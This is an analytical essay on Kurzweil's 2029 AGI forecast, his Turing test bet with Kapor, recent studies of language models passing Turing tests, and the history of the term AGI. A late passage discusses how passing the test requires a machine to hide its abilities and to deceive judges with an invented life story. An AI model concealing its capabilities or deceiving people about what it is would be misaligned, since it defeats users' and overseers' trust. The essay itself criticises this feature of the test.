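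Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that anything like Kurzweil's timetable would require a massive acceleration in understanding the brain. They instead expected a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the further they get into a natural system. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they added that evolution had shaped every structure in the brain for a particular purpose, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors.

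AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the rest of their case. People could get the software by understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought all three were unlikely by 2045. He argued that even a good scan would not be enough to duplicate the brain unless someone knew how its parts behave. He also expected attempts to build from scratch to fail, because AI research was not improving exponentially and would meet the same complexity brake.

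Much of this dispute is about whether the brain consists mostly of repetition or mostly of special cases. Kurzweil's example of repetition, the cerebellum, is a good one, though it may also be the most favourable he could have picked. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book, cited only an essay from 2001 and did not address the book's arguments. That may be fair, but neither the book nor Allen provided a measure of progress in understanding the brain that would settle the question. AI Impacts points out that slow progress and a long way to go do not show that scientists will miss a specific date, unless someone can say how slow the progress is and how much remains to be done.

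Academic AI researchers also debated the argument. In *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), McDermott questioned whether Kurzweil had shown that AI would succeed, and argued against a Singularity brought about by AI that repeatedly improves itself. Ben Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He found McDermott's objections to self-improving AI unconvincing and thought Kurzweil had done an excellent job of developing one plausible scenario, in which human-level AI first arrives through brain emulation. But he also considered other routes plausible, including one in which AI systems that are not human-like reach human level first by operating in virtual worlds.

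Other routes to human-level AI make Kurzweil's single date harder to defend. He worked out how far an error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move the date, but he did nothing similar for the software, which was much more uncertain. With no reliable timetable for any of the routes, a range of a few decades would have been more reasonable.

### How the forecast compares with events

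Computing did keep getting cheaper. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, also transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that the amount of computing a dollar buys had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in 86 years, or one every eighteen months on average. So the growth continued through every change of hardware, though more slowly on average than the yearly doubling he reported in 2005. The average includes the slower early decades, so it cannot show whether the recent pace matched his forecast. His total also ends with an Nvidia chip, and chips designed for AI are much better at AI's repetitive calculations than at general work. He had predicted that specialised chips would help in this way.

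The $1,000 computer has been less important than he expected. Companies train their best AI systems in data centres with many thousands of chips, so progress has depended on how much they spend as well as on how much computing power each dollar buys.

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are based on language models rather than on brain scans. Language models are neural networks that companies train on enormous quantities of text and then train further on tasks. Neural networks descend from a simplified model of the neuron published in 1943, but developers train them by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to adjust the strength of its connections. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that real brains do not appear to have the connections this would need. Neuroscientists still do not have working models of all the regions he listed.

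Another passage in the book came much closer to what happened. Kurzweil described how one of his companies had taught a computer to recognise speech by playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its errors. Developers build language models in a broadly similar way, with far more data and computing. His point about the genome also looks better now, because the program that defines a language model is tiny compared with what the model learns in training, much as the genome is tiny compared with an adult brain. Kurzweil based his date on reverse-engineering the brain, though he could have based it on learning from data.

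In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil did allow that the brain was not the only source of intelligent algorithms and until recently had not even been a major one. He was using it as "an existence proof" that the methods would be available within a couple of decades. The brain does prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible. If neuroscientists had been on course to explain it by the late 2020s, it could also have set a latest date for human-level AI, because any other route could only have brought the date forward. They were not on course, so the brain did not establish 2029 as the latest date.

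Allen and Greaves seem to have been right about the brain but wrong about AI. They assumed that the difficulty of understanding intelligence would hold back anyone trying to build it from scratch. Engineers have avoided much of that difficulty because they can train a network to do something without being able to explain how it does it.

In the Barcelona talk, Kurzweil said that Stanford had organised a conference in 2000 in response to his prediction, and that several hundred AI experts attended. He said about 80 per cent of them agreed that machines would reach AGI but thought it would take a hundred years, while he alone expected it by 2029. He was recalling this twenty-five years later, has an interest in the story, and cited no record of a vote. Few people used the term AGI in 2000, so the experts probably answered a question in other words. In the 1972 survey, 59 per cent of the computer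 scientists had expected adult-level machines within fifty years, so a consensus of a hundred years would mean that opinion had become much more pessimistic, which is possible after two busts in AI funding. But Kurzweil was less alone than his story suggests. He himself said in 2005 that Moravec had already reached a similar conclusion in 1988 about when machines would overtake people.

If a machine meets Kurzweil's standard by 2029, his forecast will have come true even though he was wrong about how. He would deserve credit for the hardware part, because training today's language models would have been far too expensive on the computers of 2005, and he saw earlier than most people how much falling computing costs would change what was possible. But the ten years he allowed for software came from an expectation about neuroscience that failed, so hitting the right year would be partly luck.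 A correct forecast would also do little to support his date for the Singularity, which requires the growth of computing to speed up greatly after the early 2030s and, in his later account, people to merge with their machines.

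## Has a machine passed the Turing test Kurzweil bet on?

No machine has passed the test that Kurzweil bet on, because nobody appears to have held it. Language models have passed shorter and easier versions, and people sometimes treat those results as settling the matter. The test in the bet is the closest Kurzweil comes to an operational definition of human-level intelligence, a procedure anyone could use to decide whether a machine qualifies. Under the rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a computer that the judges can't reliably distinguish from a human "is considered to have demonstrated human-level intelligence".

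### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In April 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. It was the first bet in the Long Now Foundation's register of long-term bets. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity the winner chooses. According to the foundation's *Wanna Bet?*, Kapor's share was $10,000.

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, granted that a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win the quiz show *Jeopardy*, since both depend on recalling facts. But a conversation can go anywhere, and he doubted that a machine could connect subjects in new ways as people do. His best argument was that a machine that learned from books would miss most of what people know about bodies, perception and feelings, because this knowledge is tacit: people have never written it down and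 mostly couldn't. A smart, determined judge could expose the machine just by asking about ordinary human experience.

Kurzweil agreed that emotion is at least as basic as thought and said it would be the main target of efforts to reverse-engineer the brain. Kapor had also pointed to hormones, which regulate emotion in ways scientists barely understood. Kurzweil answered that the hormone system is far simpler than the brain's networks and carries much less information.

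Companies trained language models largely on text, the method Kapor thought would fail, and the models learned to talk rather well about feelings and physical experience. Neither he nor Kurzweil quite foresaw this. People apparently write down more of their tacit knowledge than Kapor supposed, or at least enough for a machine to imitate how they talk about it.

### The rules of the bet

Kurzweil and Kapor spent months negotiating the rules. A three-person committee runs the test: Kurzweil or his nominee, Kapor or his nominee, and a third person those two choose. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", the people the machine competes against. The judges should not know the foils, personally or by reputation.

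Each judge chats by text for two hours with the machine and two hours with each foil, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The machine and the foils all try to seem human and may invent their life stories. Judges and foils may not have their intelligence enhanced by machines, even by an external computer, so a judge presumably can't run the answers through an AI detector.

To pass, the machine must do both of these things:

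1. It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
2. It must do well enough when each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). Its median rank, the middle one of its three, must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two foils.

Suppose the judges give these ranks:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
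| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The machine's median rank is higher than those of foils B and C, so it passes the ranking part. It still needs two judges to call it human. If each judge calls only the candidate they ranked lowest a machine, all three will have called the real machine human. But the rules don't require judges to call only one candidate a machine, and Judge 2 might well decide that both foil C and the machine are computers.

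Even a perfect imitation of a human would fail the ranking part of a single trial almost half the time by chance. If the judges ranked the candidates at random, the machine would pass this part 9 times in 16, or about 56 per cent of the time.

Each session must include at least three trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how to combine the results. With three trials, a perfect imitation's chance of passing would be at most 18 per cent if it had to pass all three, 59 per cent if it had to pass two, and 92 per cent if it had to pass only one. The committee could effectively decide the bet by choosing among these rules, so it ought to choose before anyone sees the results.

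### Eugene Goostman and the 30 per cent mark

The best-known early claim that a machine had passed came from the University of Reading, which held a competition at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) describes 30 judges conducting five-minute typed interviews, with a pass mark of 30 per cent. Trader's *Chat Bot Passes Turing Test* (2014) reports that a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human.

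The pass mark came from Turing's forecast about the year 2000, which he never offered as a standard for passing. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, objected that a machine can pass only if judges do no better than chance, but these judges had identified the program almost 70 per cent of the time. The judges also had to hold two conversations at once during the five minutes, and one estimated that this left time for only four or five exchanges with each candidate. The program relied on changing the subject and giving vague replies. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4."

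People wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet, but he refused the congratulations. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) argued that the chatbot's pose as a child with limited English effectively restricted the conversation, and that five-minute conversations made it easy to fool naive judges. When he tried the chatbot himself, it couldn't say how many marbles would be in a bowl of two if he added two more, and it kept telling him he hadn't said where he lived, even after he had. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result settled the bet, Kapor replied "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

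WNYC's *The Turing Test Is Not What You Think It Is* (2014) found such reactions odd and compared the result to a weaker football team winning on penalties. But football teams accept the shoot-out rules before the match, and nobody had agreed that fooling a third of the judges counted as winning.

### Five minutes with a language model

Language models did much better. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each participant chat for five minutes with either a person or a machine and then say which it was. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time. The figure was 22 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, and 67 per cent for real people, so participants could still tell GPT-4 from a person to some extent.

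Jones and Bergen then ran a harder version, first reported in 2025, in which each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once and had to pick the human. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that 126 students and 158 people recruited online took part, some as judges and the rest as the hidden humans. In some games the researchers instructed the model to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. They later repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats.

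The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. A judge who guessed at random would do so half the time.

| Model | 5 minutes, persona | 5 minutes, no persona | 15 minutes, persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |

GPT-4.5 with a persona did more than pass, since judges chose it over the real person in almost three out of four games. Without the persona, it failed. Bergen's explanation was that the models can seem human but are less able to work out what that takes. Kurzweil could fairly answer that a persona is part of the software, and the rules of his bet allow any software. But the committee writes the computer's instructions, so Kapor's side would have a chance to dispute this.

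Extending the chat from five minutes to fifteen made no visible difference for LLaMa. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, but it was a different model facing different judges, so it is unclear whether the extra time caused the drop. Each judge in the bet would have two hours with the machine, eight times as long.

### Longer chats and better judges

The longest of the recent tests took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and the 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because its training data contains less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. They also had the model write its own persona, to answer the complaint that researchers had been doing part of the work. Seventeen judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose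 the machine and 3 were undecided.

The model passed by the researchers' own standard, but the test was easier than its length suggests. Judges asked only about five questions each on average, whereas two hours of messaging would leave room for dozens. The software also showed both answers together and told the model to write about as many words as the human had. In Kurzweil's test, the machine would presumably have to imitate human typing speed and decide how much to write. With only 36 games, the result is also compatible with a true detection rate of about two in three.

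Judges who went by the style of the language, often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they looked for memories and personal tastes, or for known weaknesses of language models, though the evidence on weaknesses comes from only 24 rounds of questions. This suggests people who know language models well would be harder to fool. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model had the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training, the kind of failure Kapor had predicted.

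The results also depend on the test's format. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation, and its human judges were right about 73 per cent of the time, so they could still often recognise machines by voice. But Kurzweil and Kapor restricted their test to text. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real group discussions with simulated ones and picked the real one 61 per cent of the time. Longer discussions were not reliably easier to identify, but participants could only read them. A judge who can ask follow-up questions should benefit more from extra time.

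None of these experiments combined two-hour chats with judges chosen for their skill at exposing machines. The results make it likely that a well-prepared model could fool ordinary people for much longer than five minutes. They are much weaker evidence that it could fool three experts who each have a whole working day, particularly if Kapor helps choose them.

### Why the bet is still open

Kurzweil, any other committee member, or the Long Now Foundation can call a session at any time. A committee member who calls one before the final session in 2029 has to find the money for it, and the foundation doesn't have to run more than two early sessions. Kurzweil needs to win only once, so he could still win the bet after a failed early attempt, though he would bear the expense and some embarrassment.

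The effort involved can't be the whole reason for waiting. Three trials would take 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the foils', which is little for a test this famous, though preparing the machine might take more. Kurzweil may want better models first, or may be content to wait for the final session.

His public statements fit either explanation. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that a large language model would pass by 2029, but that a valid test has to last hours and needs a judge who is "fairly sophisticated" about what computers can do. He suggested that it might take days or weeks to be convinced. He complained that a model at the time could work out how many legs ten elephants have and then fail when asked about eleven. According to Wink's account of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil considers the test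 in the bet more rigorous than the one chatbots had already passed.

In June 2024 Kurzweil also corrected a report that he had changed his predicted date for AGI. *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (Marcus, 2024) contains an email in which Kurzweil said he still expected AGI by 2029 and defined it as AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can. Kapor seems to have made no public comment on the bet since his reply to the Long Now Foundation in 2014.

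Barnett (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* Forecasters there put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 per cent.

### Intelligence or skill at imitation?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, wrote in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that fooling people for a few minutes "is not the measure of intelligence, and never was". In the year of GPT-4.5's success, IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* noted that leading models still made mistakes few people would, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

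Jones and Bergen's own experiments support this objection, at least for short tests. In the five-minute games, judges picked ELIZA as the human 23 per cent of the time and GPT-4o only 21 per cent of the time, although GPT-4o could write programs and explain physics and ELIZA could do neither. The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it better at reasoning. Most judges made small talk, and they tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. Bergen concluded that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

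People can fail this kind of test too. Sociologists have long used the same game to see whether members of one group can pass as members of another. Segersven and Henttonen report that second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. They lacked some of that group's inside knowledge, not human intelligence, and a machine could fail for the same reason.

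Kurzweil's best defence is that his test is much harder. In two hours a judge can teach the machine an unfamiliar game and see whether it learns, or return to something it said ninety minutes earlier. Tricks that work for five exchanges probably wouldn't work for two hours. A machine that passed would have shown a wide range of abilities, and it seems perverse to call all of them imitation. It makes little sense to say that someone who follows every argument they hear is only imitating the ability to do so.

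But the harder test still penalises a machine for being too good. If it solves a difficult equation in a second, or knows both Finnish tax law and medieval music, the judge will know it is a machine. Turing's imaginary machine paused for thirty seconds and then got a sum wrong, and Wink reports that Kurzweil makes the same point in his 2024 book, that AI now has to play dumb because it is too fast and knows too much. As machines get further ahead of people, they have to hide more of their ability, and hiding it well requires detailed knowledge of what people can't do.

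The machine also has to defend an invented life story under questioning, which requires skill in deception that most users would not want in an assistant. A company could build a machine that did every kind of intellectual work better than people without ever training it to pretend to be human.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng has proposed a test without this problem in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*. A judge designs several days of remote work, such as training for a call centre and then taking the calls, and the machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. This is close to Nilsson's employment test, except that a judge chooses the job. A machine can't fail Ng's test for being faster or better informed than its human rival, as it could in Kurzweil's. Kapor could therefore win the bet in 2029 even if machines had by then overtaken people at most intellectual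 work.

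## Where did the term AGI come from, and is it what Kurzweil meant?

In 2005 Kurzweil expected "strong AI" by 2029. In his June 2024 email he expected "AGI" by the same year, as if he had only changed the label. The two ideas overlap a great deal, but other people coined "AGI", and most of them cared less about whether a machine had reached the human level than about how many kinds of problems it could handle.

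### Two inventions of one term

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a nanotechnology conference in November 1997. Gubrud (1997) feared that self-replicating machines would let rival countries build enormous arsenals within days, giving each a reason to strike first. He thought advanced AI could create much the same danger by itself. During the Cold War, the pace of weapons production had depended on people, who get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. A general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit.

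Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do essentially any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples ranged from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not copy the brain, be "conscious", or have any other ability that the work doesn't require.

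Gubrud's definition is closer to Nilsson's employment test than to Turing's conversation test. A machine that could run a factory but couldn't tell a joke might satisfy it, yet would fail the test Kurzweil bet on. The first condition is odd because it concerns how the machine is built. Read literally, it would exclude a simpler machine that did all the same work.

The term spread from a different source. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of papers on machines with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too controversial. He also worked on narrow AI, such as applying machine learning to genetic data, and considered that real too. He emailed friends for other ideas. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel credited Shane Legg with the term. Legg was a former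 employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel was less sure who came up with the term. He said it was either Legg or Peter Voss, a software entrepreneur, and that both might think they invented it. The group had already considered "broad AI" and "wide AI". Another contributor, Pei Wang, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows Chinese word order, but the others worried that Americans would read GAI as "gay".

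Voss told InTechnology, an Intel podcast, that he, Legg and Goertzel settled on the title together in 2002. The Atlas Society's biographical note, *Peter Voss*, dates the term's invention to 2001. The accounts agree on the people involved, but without the emails nobody can say who typed the phrase first. None of the three seems to have known of Gubrud's paper, which Goertzel heard about a few years later.

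The publication date of *Artificial General Intelligence* also causes confusion. Goertzel and Voss both remember it as 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says Goertzel popularised the term in 2007. The hardcover came out on 30 November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date. That was after *The Singularity Is Near*, so Kurzweil can't have been rejecting the book's term when he wrote "strong AI".

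By then, Goertzel and his colleague Bruce Klein had already held the first AGI workshop, in May 2006, which brought academic and industrial researchers together with futurists. Goertzel (2007) was surprised by how small the gap between these groups was, and thought many of the academics were more interested in superhuman AI than they liked to admit at work. He guessed that 50 of the 2,000 people at a mainstream AI conference wanted to discuss the subject, and he expected a revival within 5 to 15 years, which was about right. The first full AGI conference followed in Memphis in March 2008. Gubrud attended the second, which took place in 2009, although Goertzel's post dates it to 2010.

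### Goertzel's case against the other names

Goertzel had two complaints about the term "strong AI". The natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems. Deep Blue, for example, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, was strong at chess. Kurzweil avoided the insult by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but those aren't opposites, because "strong" describes level and "narrow" describes range.

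Goertzel also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" in Searle's sense, as a claim about minds. Because the phrase had two meanings, a philosopher could deny that strong AI was possible without contradicting an engineer who built it.

Several founders of the field backed the term "human-level AI", but Goertzel disliked it more. He thought it set the goal too low, since people are probably not very intelligent compared with all possible minds. He also found it ambiguous, because he could understand "human-like" but didn't know what "human level" would mean for a radically non-human mind. Suppose a machine proves theorems better than any mathematician but can't follow a children's story. There is no agreed way to weigh those two abilities against each other and give the machine a single level.

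However, Chace reports in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* that although Goertzel called the human level arbitrary, he accepted that it was an important yardstick for economists and sociologists, if not for mathematicians like himself. This is a large concession, because most people who ask when AGI will arrive want to know when machines will be able to do their jobs, and the human yardstick isn't arbitrary for that question.

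Goertzel also used the phrase "human-level" in the title of his December 2007 reply to Kurzweil and McDermott, *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. If AGI had already meant a machine at the human level, "human-level" would have been redundant. As he used the term, an AGI had to be general, but it could be rather unintelligent or far more intelligent than any person, so he had to say which kind he was discussing.

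He was never very fond of his own choice either, and he had doubts about all three words:

- **Artificial** suggests an artifice or tool, but he hoped to build agents with purposes of their own. He also thought that machines are as much a part of nature as people are. He preferred "synthetic intelligence", which a friend used and which never caught on.
- **General** promises too much, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.
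- **Intelligence** has no clear meaning outside highly abstract mathematics. He mentioned a paper by Legg and a colleague that collected more than 70 definitions.

The term AGI caught on partly because people already knew what AI was and psychologists already spoke of "general intelligence". Psychologists had found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they called the common element the g factor. The association is a little misleading, because the g factor is a pattern among people and machines may not share it. Deep Blue's skill at chess, for example, was no evidence that it could do anything else.

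### A definition with no human in it

Legg and the mathematician Marcus Hutter took the shift from level to generality to its limit. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviewed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers, reduced them to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed that ability mathematically.

Legg and Hutter start with an agent, which is anything that chooses actions, and an environment, which is whatever responds to those actions. After each action, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Researchers who test animals use food in the same way, because they can't explain the task to a rat. Legg and Hutter didn't want to assume that a machine would understand instructions either.

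An agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments whose workings a computer could calculate, chance included, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
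- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total.
- Υ (upsilon) is the final score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to either infinity or zero.

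Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. An agent in an unfamiliar environment also has to guess the pattern from limited evidence. Because of the weighting, agents that guess the simple pattern will score better on average.

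Deep Blue scores very badly on this measure. It collects almost all the available reward at chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter compared it with a very basic learning program that records which actions have paid off after which observations, picks the best one nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. This program would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit at least some of the structure in a vast number of environments. The ranking makes sense as a measure of generality, though it would seem absurd to anyone who defined intelligence by peak performance.

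An agent's score under the formula doesn't depend on how humans or any other agents perform. An IQ places a person within a population, and Legg and Hutter thought such a relative scale would be useless for machines that might differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. A person would be scored like any other agent, and they weren't sure people would do well, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

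Nobody can calculate the score, though. To find K(μ), one has to rule out every shorter program that might describe the environment, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify which. The total also covers infinitely many environments. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which would get the highest possible score, is impossible to build for similar reasons.

Legg and Hutter accepted this but argued that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern at all, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them. The argument is good, and the Reading competition supports it, because a chatbot reached the pass mark there by posing as a boy.

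Although the definition doesn't refer to humans, it depends on the choice of a reference machine, a more serious weakness that Legg and Hutter also acknowledged. Changing the machine changes the complexities of the tasks and can reverse the ranking of two agents. On a computer with the rules of chess built in, chess would take very few bits to describe and Deep Blue would score much higher. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple, but they had no elegant way to choose one.

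Other researchers reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds the appeal to Occam's razor unconvincing as a basis for the measure. One reason for doubt is that a preference for simple explanations, which is a way of making predictions, doesn't obviously imply that success in simple worlds should count most. Paid work presumably takes very long programs to describe, so the gap in ability between Kurzweil's shoppers and his engineers would hardly affect the score, though by his own account that gap decides whether machines can improve themselves.

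A single number also hides the distinction that Goertzel wanted the new term to express, because a mediocre agent with great breadth could get the same score as an excellent but narrower one. Goertzel later proposed a formal measure of generality separate from the degree of intelligence, which suggests that he saw the problem.

### How close was this to Kurzweil's idea?

The people who named AGI didn't share one theory, so a comparison has to keep some of them apart.

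| | Kurzweil, 2005 | Gubrud | Goertzel and Legg | Voss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference human | Average educated person, later the best in each field | Whoever does the work now | None | A person who is learning |
| Breadth | The full human range, tested through language | Any industrial or military work | As wide as possible | Any skill a person can learn |
| Route | Reverse-engineering the brain | Open | Open | Programs designed to learn and reason from little data |

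Goertzel and Legg are furthest from Kurzweil in how they use humans as a reference point. Kurzweil defined his goal by comparison with people, even when he expected machines to surpass them. For Goertzel and Legg, human level had no special scientific meaning and was just a point machines would pass on the way to something else. Gubrud agreed with them that real systems would probably develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence, but he kept people in his definition because he wanted to know what would happen when armies no longer needed people.

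Voss disagreed with Kurzweil about what the machine must show. On InTechnology he said that the essential thing was the ability to learn almost any skill, and that having a lot of knowledge was not intelligence. A child knows very little but can learn almost anything. He denied that language models were AGI, however much knowledge they contained, because the core of a model stays fixed after training, and new information from a conversation can enter only its short-term memory.

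A model with fixed weights could win Kurzweil his bet, but Voss would say it wasn't AGI because it would retain nothing from one conversation to the next. Even if a judge taught it something new, two hours would hardly be enough to find out whether it could learn a profession.

Voss also required less physical ability. He liked to cite Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who could barely move, as proof that high intelligence needs neither full senses nor dexterity. Kurzweil, by contrast, counted physical skill as part of intelligence.

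They differ over consciousness much less than the argument over Searle might suggest. Gubrud explicitly didn't require it, and Legg and Hutter set no conditions on what goes on inside an agent. In the interview *Ben Goertzel*, Goertzel called everyday ideas about consciousness "damaging and distracting" for anyone designing an AGI, though he said they could be refined into something useful, such as a system's focus of attention. Kurzweil was more willing to say that machines would be conscious, but he didn't require it either.

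Gubrud and Kurzweil also agreed about what would follow human-level AI. Gubrud wrote that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a machine doesn't tire and its copies don't need twenty years of schooling. Kurzweil made nearly the same argument eight years later, and had been making a version of it since at least 1991, when he said in an interview that a machine equal to people in some areas would necessarily be far superior in others, as TechRadar recounted. Gubrud went on to warn of an arms race between countries with automated armies, while Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines. Those are differences about politics, so both men could still have been talking about the same technology.

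AGI was close to what Kurzweil meant in what machines would eventually be able to do, but it was a different idea about what to measure along the way. Kurzweil would look for the year in which machines caught up with people, which Legg and Hutter's scale doesn't identify.

### Kurzweil's rising standard

Kurzweil adopted the new term gradually. In 2011 Goertzel noted that Kurzweil still liked "strong AI" but sometimes said "AGI". By the 2020s he was using "AGI" and "human-level intelligence" interchangeably when recounting his 1999 forecast, as the talks collected in *Ray Kurzweil* show. He almost always gave the date as 2029, though a profile in Fortune reports that he expected computers to surpass people by 2027.

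Kurzweil was just as relaxed about the Turing test. When an interviewer for Science Friday asked whether he still expected a machine to pass it in 2029, he replied that Elon Musk was saying two years and he himself was saying five. In June 2024 he made the same comparison in the Observer, a British newspaper, but about AGI.

In that interview, which ZME Science quotes, Kurzweil distinguished human-level intelligence from AGI. Human-level intelligence meant matching the most skilled people in a particular field, and he said AI would do that by 2029 "in most respects". AGI meant doing everything that any human can do, but better. He admitted that this sounded harder but said it was coming at the same time.

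These statements are inconsistent. Kurzweil allowed that for a few years after 2029, AI might still fall short of the best people at a few things, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays or producing deep new philosophy. But if AGI has to beat every human at everything, falling short in even one of these areas would delay it. By his own definitions, AGI should arrive a few years after human-level intelligence.

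His email to Marcus the same month gave yet another standard.

| When | What he expected by 2029 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A machine that passes the Turing test | An average educated person |
| June 2024, email | "AGI": any cognitive task | An educated person |
| June 2024, Observer | "Human-level intelligence", in most respects | The most skilled people in each field |
| June 2024, Observer | "AGI": everything people do, but better | Every human being |

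Kurzweil described AGI to the technology network TWiT as matching "what an expert in every field can do", all at once. That is harder than anything in his 2005 forecast for 2029, since no person is an expert in every field, but it doesn't require the machine to beat the experts.

All of these standards have some basis in the 2005 book, which also predicted that machines would combine the peak skills of different people. But Kurzweil expected that to happen later, with AI starting to upstage people only at the end of the 2030s. The publisher Penguin summarises *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) as predicting that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and greatly surpass it during the 2030s. Kurzweil has in effect moved the second stage of his forecast forward by about ten years and merged it with the first, while presenting 2029 as the date he has always given.

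Kurzweil has made his target harder to meet, which doesn't count against his original forecast. Readers would be right to distrust him if he had made it easier as the deadline approached. If a machine beats everyone at everything by 2029, it will easily have met the 2005 standard too. He also had some reason for confidence in 2024, when AI was improving quickly and others were predicting earlier dates than his.

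The harder version is a new forecast, though, and it has much less support, because the calculation that gave Kurzweil 2029 doesn't produce a date for surpassing the best people in every field. Since the standard has risen this far and the date hasn't moved, either the first forecast was too cautious or the second is too bold, and he hasn't said which.

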